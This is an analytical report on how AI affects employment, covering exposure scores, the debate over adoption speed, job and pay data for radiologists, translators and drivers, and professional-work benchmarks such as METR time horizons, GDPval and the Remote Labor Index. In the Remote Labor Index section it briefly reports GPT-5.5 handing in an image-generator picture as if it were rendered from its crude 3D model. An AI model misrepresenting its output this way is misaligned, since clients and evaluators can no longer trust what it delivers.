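Many headlines about the share of jobs at risk come from exposure scores, which rate how far machines could do or assist with the tasks in each occupation. The best-known scores come from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine O\*NET measures of skills and abilities that were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and 47% of American employment was in occupations that scored above 70%.

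In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks instead of whole occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed in this sense, and about 19% had at least half. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied actual use, matching 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to work activities. They scored occupations by how often people asked for help with those activities, how well the chatbot did and how much of the activity it covered, and interpreters and translators scored highest.

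None of these methods estimates when automation will happen. Frey and Osborne wrote that the changes might take "perhaps a decade or two", but that was their own judgement, not an output of their model. The scores also go out of date. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave interpreters and translators a 38% probability of being automatable and taxi drivers 89%, whereas a score based on chatbot conversations barely measures the automation of driving.

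Exposure scores are useful for choosing which occupations to watch, but employment can rise or fall in an occupation with a high score. Two occupations with the same values of $s$ and $a$ have the same exposure, yet labour demand could fall to 0.89 in one and rise to 1.12 in the other. Gans and Goldfarb argue that scores which simply add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. In a later paper on job redesign, Gans is more cautious, arguing that the scores can overstate or understate displacement and that researchers have to measure how employers rearrange the work.

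### Why adoption might take decades

The most influential argument for long delays is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate inventing an AI method from building products with it, deciding to use those products, and making the wider changes in organisations and law that let use spread. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in AI models need not change the economy suddenly. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

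Electricity is their main precedent. It took decades to raise productivity because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and reorganised the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American medical records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors already knew about.

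Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying and supervising what AI does as it takes over more tasks. That may keep people in control but employ few of them. Waymo, for instance, needs far fewer remote assistants than cars.

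The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI companies face few barriers to using their own models, and in the group's scenario this produces systems capable enough to help remove barriers elsewhere. The paper accepts that work requiring robots and refitted factories faces more barriers.

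These figures are good evidence that people have not been slow to use AI, but they provide little evidence about whether it replaces workers. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still treats the patient herself, and her private use of it does not bring a hospital closer to getting a licence for software that acts alone.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI must learn from deployment. Second Thoughts explains the slow view, in which research advances through repeated feedback from real use, while *AI 2027* describes superintelligence emerging in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless cars, which took two decades partly because companies could not safely expand their road tests faster. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or 20 hours of practice, and attributes the delay to how inefficiently current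 AI learns. Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed work zones fits both arguments, because the company had to discover those failures on the road, but a human learner would have needed far less experience to avoid them.

In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast would hold even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. It therefore has to be tested against records of deployment, not a new model's test scores. The LEAP panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, at least five times the share in August 2024. If that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption would look weaker, though people would still be working those hours.

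Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where an institution must approve the machine or reorganise around it, as with reading mammograms or driving on motorways, and much weaker where customers can stop ordering the human service. A shop that wants its product pages in Polish can use machine translation without a new building or a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor list translators among the few occupations that have already lost a substantial number of jobs.

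## Employment and pay of radiologists, translators and drivers

Of the three occupations, only translation shows falling employment in American statistics, and the fall is small so far. Radiologists are hard to hire, and their pay is rising quickly. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers have the fastest projected growth, although driverless cars already carry passengers in 15 metropolitan areas.

### Official figures and projections

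The table draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, *Interpreters and Translators*, *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* and *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. The number of advertised radiology posts comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Median pay of employees, May 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Vacancies or openings |
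|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28,700 | $420,860 | +3% | 7,469 advertised posts, May 2026 |
| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | $60,170 | +2% | 6,000 openings a year |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | 204,200 | $42,100 | +12% | Part of 55,900 a year, with shuttle drivers and chauffeurs |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2,235,100 (2024) | $58,640 | +4% (2024–34) | 237,600 openings a year |

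Most of the openings in the last column come from people retiring or changing occupation, so a shrinking occupation can still have thousands of openings.

The projections assume that AI will resemble earlier technologies, so they can't be evidence that it will. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in 2035. Its staff adjust the figures for new technology only where they see convincing evidence.

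The bureau's reasoning about translators also looks out of date. The bureau says that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, but machines matched or beat agency translations in 10 of 15 language pairs at WMT in 2025. Some of its other reasons, such as rising demand for sign language on video calls, concern interpreters. The bureau counts the two professions together, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in translation.

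An earlier projection for the same occupation was too high. The bureau expected 80,300 jobs by 2026, up 18% from 2016, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. Slator also reports that there were 78,300 jobs in 2023. The number fell to 75,300 in 2024 (O\*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*) and 73,900 in 2025, a drop of almost 6% in two years, though changes in the bureau's methods between editions could account for some of it.

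### Why radiologists are scarce

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Total American employment grew at least as fast, by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025. The newest official projection for radiologists is 3% growth, the same as for all occupations, though *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites expected growth of 5% as a sign that radiology is outpacing other work.

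The scarcity is clearer in pay. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, while Becker's, a healthcare news publisher, reports a 3% rise for doctors in general. The official median is much lower, partly because it leaves out self-employed doctors and partly because very high earners raise an average more than a median. The 7,469 advertised posts amount to one for every four working radiologists, although two recruiters may advertise the same post. Of these, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

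Hospitals can't fill radiology posts quickly, because radiologists train for five or six years after medical school. If Hinton's 2016 prediction put any students off choosing radiology, the workforce would have started to feel the effect only in about 2022. Training places reached a record 1,208 in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa (2025) in *The Algorithm Will See You Now*. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29% shortage of consultant radiologists in 2024 and expects 39% by 2029. The college represents the profession, so its estimate may be too high.

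One explanation for the shortage of radiologists is that AI made imaging cheaper, so doctors ordered more of it. Another is that an ageing population needed more scans, and AI saved too little time to offset the extra work.

Most of the 25% rise in radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025 must have come from doctors ordering more scans for patients of the same age, because the population is growing and ageing too slowly to explain it. Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, calculated that if Americans of each age kept having scans at the present rate, population growth and ageing would together add 17% to 27% between 2023 and 2055, depending on the type of scan. That is about 5% over seven years.

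AI that helps with reading can't explain much of the increase in scans either. The co-founder of Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of reports, says it saves radiologists close to an hour a shift. If every radiologist had used it, shifts lasted ten hours and reading made up half the price of a scan, the price could have fallen by 5%. That would produce 25% more scans only if the elasticity of demand were above 4, which is implausible when insurers pay for most scans.

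AI in the scanner is more likely to have increased demand for radiologists. It can produce a high-quality MRI image from fewer measurements, so one machine can take more patients a day. This gives radiologists more scans to read without automating any of their work. Quiroz-Gutierrez says AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster are partly responsible for the rise in scans, but nobody quoted in the article estimates how much they contribute. Researchers could find out by comparing hospitals that bought the same scanner software at different times. For now, it seems most likely that AI has had only a modest effect on radiologists' employment in either direction, and that the shortage comes mainly from doctors ordering more scans while new radiologists enter the profession slowly.

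### Google Translate and translators' jobs

The most detailed study of translators' employment mostly covers the years before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. If machine translation replaces translators, their employment should have grown more slowly where people took up the app fastest. In outline, the comparison is

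$$g_i = \alpha - \beta u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g_i$ is the growth in translators' jobs in place $i$, $u_i$ is the rise in the use of Google Translate there, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.7, so a rise of one percentage point in use went with job growth about 0.7 points lower. (Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives 0.71.)

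This simple comparison could mislead. Cities that attract many immigrants may need more translators and also use Google Translate more, which would hide some of the damage to jobs. If a city is losing translators for other reasons, people there may use Google Translate because no translator is available, which would exaggerate the damage. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs, and looked only at the differences in use that it predicts. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect where machine translation should have none. Both checks supported the original result.

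Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates that a total of about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs were created between 2010 and 2023. The official count for 2023 was 78,300 jobs, so this would make the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. The estimate measures slower job growth and does not count people who lost their jobs.

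The study also covers other jobs that use a foreign language, such as sales or customer service. Where more people used machine translation, fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. An employer who stops asking for Spanish may still hire someone, so the decline reflects a drop in the value of language skills more than a loss of jobs.

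The estimate of 28,000 is less certain than the finding that machine translation slowed job growth. A comparison between places can't detect an effect that was equally strong everywhere. Translators also work remotely, so when companies in Boston switch to Google Translate, the person who loses work may live in Denver. This would tend to make the measured effect too small. The measure of use reflects local interest in Google Translate, which includes interest from tourists and students as well as from companies that might have hired a translator. The data end in 2023, so they cover only about a year of competition from ChatGPT.

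*Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies. This conclusion and the result from Llanos-Paredes and Frey can both be true, because they measured whether vacancies grew more slowly than they would have without the apps. That can happen even when the number of vacancies holds steady or rises.

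### Freelance work and post-editing rates

Clients on freelance platforms buy translation one job at a time, so changes show up there sooner than in official statistics. In 2016 and 2017, Google introduced a much better translation system based on neural networks. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* compared the change in work affected by the new system with the change in other work over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). It found that purchases of human translation fell, both across the platform and for individual translators. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* examined the same event and found a larger effect on standardised jobs than on creative ones.

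*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) estimated that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell to 20–50% below its expected trend. The sharpest drop was in jobs lasting one to three weeks. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* cites an Oxford Internet Institute index in which new translation projects fell by almost 50% in two years. That figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes any decline in freelance work that had other causes. Short jobs for new clients are the easiest to give to a chatbot, so the fall was probably smaller in the profession as a whole.

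Translators who still have work are often paid less for it. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal and financial texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half, which means working twice as fast to earn the same. Post-editing is usually faster than translating from scratch, but the difference varied widely in Terribile's data. A translator who works 50% faster at half the rate earns a quarter less per hour.

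Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* gave a milder account in 2023. Post-edited translation cost about 40% less. Translators earned less per word but completed more words an hour, and clients had more text translated.

Surveys suggest that lower incomes are common among translators. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their income. When the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed translators that year, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI and 43% said their income had fallen. Members with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

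Official figures show that the median employed translator earns 18% more than the median American employee, but the Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the economy's average. Both can be true if the newspaper compared translators' wages with the mean for the whole economy, which is well above the median.

Cheaper translation also has benefits that these figures don't include. In 2014 the online marketplace eBay introduced its own system for translating listings and searches for Spanish-speaking customers in Latin America. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) compared sales to those countries with sales elsewhere and found that the system raised exports by 10.9%. Few sellers would have paid a translator to put a listing for a used camera into Spanish, so most of this added trade probably didn't change the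 amount of work for translators.

### What headcounts miss

If a freelance translator used to work 1,500 hours a year at $40 an hour and now gets 900 hours at $28, she has lost 58% of her income. She still counts as one translator. No employer can make her redundant, and she may carry on for years because her training is of little use elsewhere. The official pay figures exclude her because they cover only employees.

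Official data suggest that nearly all of the decline in employment among translators and interpreters between 2023 and 2025 was among the self-employed. Their share of the total fell from 32% to 28%, which implies that their number fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. The calculation is approximate because the shares are rounded and come from separate editions of the data, but it fits the evidence from freelance platforms.

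The number of people entering an occupation can also fall before anyone in it loses a job. According to the official projection, nearly 6,000 translators and interpreters, about 8% of the total, leave the occupation each year. If nobody replaced them, the occupation would shrink by more than a third in five years without any dismissals. Hours, pay rates and the number of newcomers are therefore better early signs of displacement than total employment.

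Even the headcount for ride-hailing is unreliable. Americans take an estimated 50 to 65 million ride-hailing trips a week. If the 204,200 drivers in the official count provided all of them, each would give 245 to 318 rides a week, which would take 80 to 160 hours at two or three rides an hour. The count must miss many drivers, probably people who drive as a second job. The official median wage is also a poor guide to their pay, since 86% of the drivers in the count are self-employed.

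### Drivers in cities with robotaxis

Drivers' hourly pay has fallen in the cities with the most driverless cars. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives these changes between July 2024 and July 2025:

| Area | Change in hourly pay |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% |
| United States | +1.0% |

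Gridwise Analytics (2026), which collects data from drivers, followed these four cities and Atlanta from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Drivers' completed trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in the five cities as nationwide. Hourly pay fell in three of the five but rose nationwide.

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of how robotaxis affect drivers' earnings. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market. The differences between cities also give reason to doubt that robotaxis explain the falls. Waymo opened to the public in Austin only in March 2025, so it can hardly account for the whole fall there by July. Phoenix has had driverless rides for much longer than the other cities but had the smallest fall.

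Ride-hailing companies' decisions also affect drivers' pay, which makes the effect of robotaxis harder to judge. According to Gridwise, the share of the fare that platforms keep fell by 17.6% over two years in cities with robotaxis, while it rose by 6.9% nationwide. Bonuses per trip nearly tripled in those cities. If Uber and Lyft are giving up some of their income to keep drivers and passengers, drivers' pay understates the pressure from robotaxis. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber can decide which rides go to human drivers. The UCLA Anderson Review describes theoretical work in which driverless cars in a shared fleet need not harm drivers and may help them, depending on how the platform assigns rides.

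Waymo's freeway service was interrupted from May to July 2026 and again from November, and these interruptions could be used to measure how robotaxis affect drivers' earnings. If robotaxis take work from people, drivers' earnings from trips that normally use a freeway, such as airport trips, should have risen during each interruption compared with earnings from short trips in the same city.

The official projection of 12% more drivers by 2035 could still hold if robotaxis grow quickly. On the middle of the three growth paths for robotaxis (70% a year until 2030), driverless cars would have about 21% of the ride-hailing market in 2035, but human drivers would still provide about 28% more rides than in 2025. On the fastest path (110% a year), they would provide about 17% fewer. The bureau attributes much of the growth it expects to rising demand for ride-hailing and does not mention driverless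 cars.

Truck drivers have had almost no competition from machines so far. Their median pay rose by 2.1% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 3.0% for all employees, but a few driverless trucks in Texas can't have caused the difference in an occupation of more than two million people. In September 2026, trucking industry employees earned an average of $33.66 an hour and worked 40.7 hours a week, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Both numbers were close to their June levels. No causal study has examined how driverless trucks affect drivers' pay, and so few of these trucks are on the road that there would be little effect to measure.

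### How the three cases compare with the theory

We can't yet tell from radiology whether partial automation creates jobs, because radiologists still read nearly every image. This is partly because Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Translation is a better test because machines do much of the work. Autor and Thompson found that when automation removes the expert part of a job, pay falls and more people do the job. The fall in translators' rates fits this pattern, and the Financial Times reports that experienced translators are refusing post-editing work while less skilled people are taking it on. But the number of translators and interpreters has fallen, probably because clients can use machine translations without having anyone check them. More companies are now doing this, according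 to the same article.

Demand has not grown enough to make up for the loss. Frey says the American translation industry's revenue rose 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose about 18% over the same period, so spending on translation fell in real terms. The volume of translation surely grew much faster than spending, but machines translated much of the extra text, as they did on eBay.

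Robotaxis take over all of a driver's work on a trip, leaving no human task that could become more valuable. Lower fares could still bring in more passengers, but Waymo's average Bay Area fare is $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. At those prices, many of Waymo's passengers would probably otherwise have ridden with human drivers. The theory would then predict that drivers wait longer between rides before their numbers fall, because self-employed people can stay logged in to the app while they earn less. The fall in trips per hour is consistent with that. Cheaper robotaxis would attract new passengers, but those passengers would ride in driverless cars, and human drivers would have to cut their fares to compete.

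## General AI systems tested on professional work

Waymo's software only drives and Transpara only reads mammograms, but a general-purpose language model can fix a program, draft a tax memo and design a ring. This range makes such models the main candidates for AGI. Estimates of how much paid work they can do vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals on 71% of the tasks in one comparison and on 2.5% of the projects in another.

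### How METR measures a time horizon

Most extrapolations start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

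An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and see the results, then attempts every task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents pass less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time and $p$ is the agent's chance of passing. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls. Setting $p$ to 80% gives the 80% time horizon:

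$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's first estimates of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. With a $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon would have been over an hour.

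A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster.

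### From two seconds to 16 hours

In the table, the GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues and the Mythos figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The others come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
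| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months) for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of that acceleration comes from the change of tasks, because the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the growth between them look faster. Four months, close to the 131-day figure, seems a reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time, and seven months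 a cautious one.

METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. The lengths of many long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

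Even the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is very rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) analysed its own statistical choices and found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR altered the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this change could only improve the record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

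### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a task of 167 hours, one working month, partly because that is roughly when a new employee starts to be useful. If the horizon doubles every $T$ months, getting there from 12 hours takes

$$T \log_2\left(\frac{167}{12}\right) \approx 3.8\,T$$

months, which is about 15 months at a four-month doubling and 27 at seven. The table adds two more cautious starting points, including the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published for Mythos in May.

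| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes at 50%, February 2026 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, May 2026 | April 2028 | September 2029 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach 50% success in mid-2029. All six dates in the table fall in the near term, so the conclusion would hold even with a large error in the starting point. It is more sensitive to a change in the trend. Growth in computing power could slow, or progress could speed up further as AI contributes to AI research, which METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

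### Why a month-long software task is not AGI

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in these areas grew at similar rates but from very different levels. In a note on the measure's limitations, published by METR in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors puts the horizon for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software has a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use.

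The tasks are also much tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions, a program can check whether the result passes, and none requires dealing with a colleague or client. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, so even a reliable one-month horizon would not show that a model could do them.

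The human times come from people new to the project. When METR gave contractors some real repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On that evidence, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take the person whose job it is between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

A system that succeeds half the time is also of limited use to an employer, who still has to find out which tasks it did correctly. The METR note says some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

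Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. These are fair criticisms of the horizon lengths, but they matter less for the forecast, because an error by a constant factor only delays it. If every horizon were ten times too long, each date in the table would be 13 months later at the faster doubling rate and 23 months later at the slower one. Witkin's conclusion would follow only if horizons on real work were also growing much more slowly.

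In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's results to the same companies' models gives task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Some of that gap arises because experts in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

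If the gap stayed at 33 times and horizons doubled every four months, the delay would be 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the dates in the table are far too early for real work. However, this record covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress was slower on their messier tasks, but even those were fairly tidy. A longer series from OpenAI, with the same tasks repeated on each new model, would help more than another METR data point in determining whether progress is slower on real work.

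### Two tests on paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and estate agents. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When GDPval launched, the older model GPT-4o scored 13.7% and GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a result that Arora (2025) discusses in *GDPVAL*, and a later update put the top model at about 74%. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the tasks in September 2026, but compared it with other models, for example on the number of steps it took, rather than with professionals.

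A score of 50% would be slightly below parity, since ties count in the AI's favour. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good professionals would each score 60% against the other. A score above 70% is still clearly better than that.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include 3D product designs, floor plans, animated adverts, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with those of the professional who was paid for the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

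The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and 16.1% according to Clark and The Decoder, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

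Better models explain only part of the rise. For the latest round, the center gave each agent over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. With the same setup, Fable 5 still did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, although it also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the $600 the average client paid, and someone would still have to reject the five in six projects that weren't acceptable.

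GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with a professional and count ties as successes, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the work. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Designing a ring or making an animation requires the model to operate graphical software and see whether the result looks right. The whole projects in the Remote Labor Index also give a model more chances to fail.

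AI's weakness at using computers also makes automatic grading unreliable. The center built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, for which it matched the human verdicts. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom but delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of one made from the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

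The center also recorded how long each project had taken the freelancer, and found that AI did no worse on the long ones. Models can finish some pieces of digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A time horizon cannot summarise results like these, so a model could reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still fail most freelance projects.

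Neither test shows that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and conclude that the tasks are too self-contained to show this. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and respond when the client changes his mind. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, experienced workers made over 60,000 ratings of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The ratings showed that AI improved gradually across most of the tasks, with few sudden jumps. For text-based office work, employers should therefore get some warning.

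### How quickly AI has overtaken other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's figures put GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year in the first period and 16 in the second. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every six months at 10 points a year and every 3.8 months at 16. The faster rate fits the four-month doubling well, but it isn't independent support, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

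Two of the hardest benchmarks remained difficult for AI systems for little more than a year combined. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works with any company's model, and the higher one from an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

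The 62.7% figure is fair for comparing models, but 99.9% is more relevant for judging what a machine can do, since a company that sells an AI worker will sell it with whatever harness suits it best. By either figure, the benchmark went from nearly impossible to at least mostly solved in under six months.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98%. Between the two results, Epoch replaced the problem set after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

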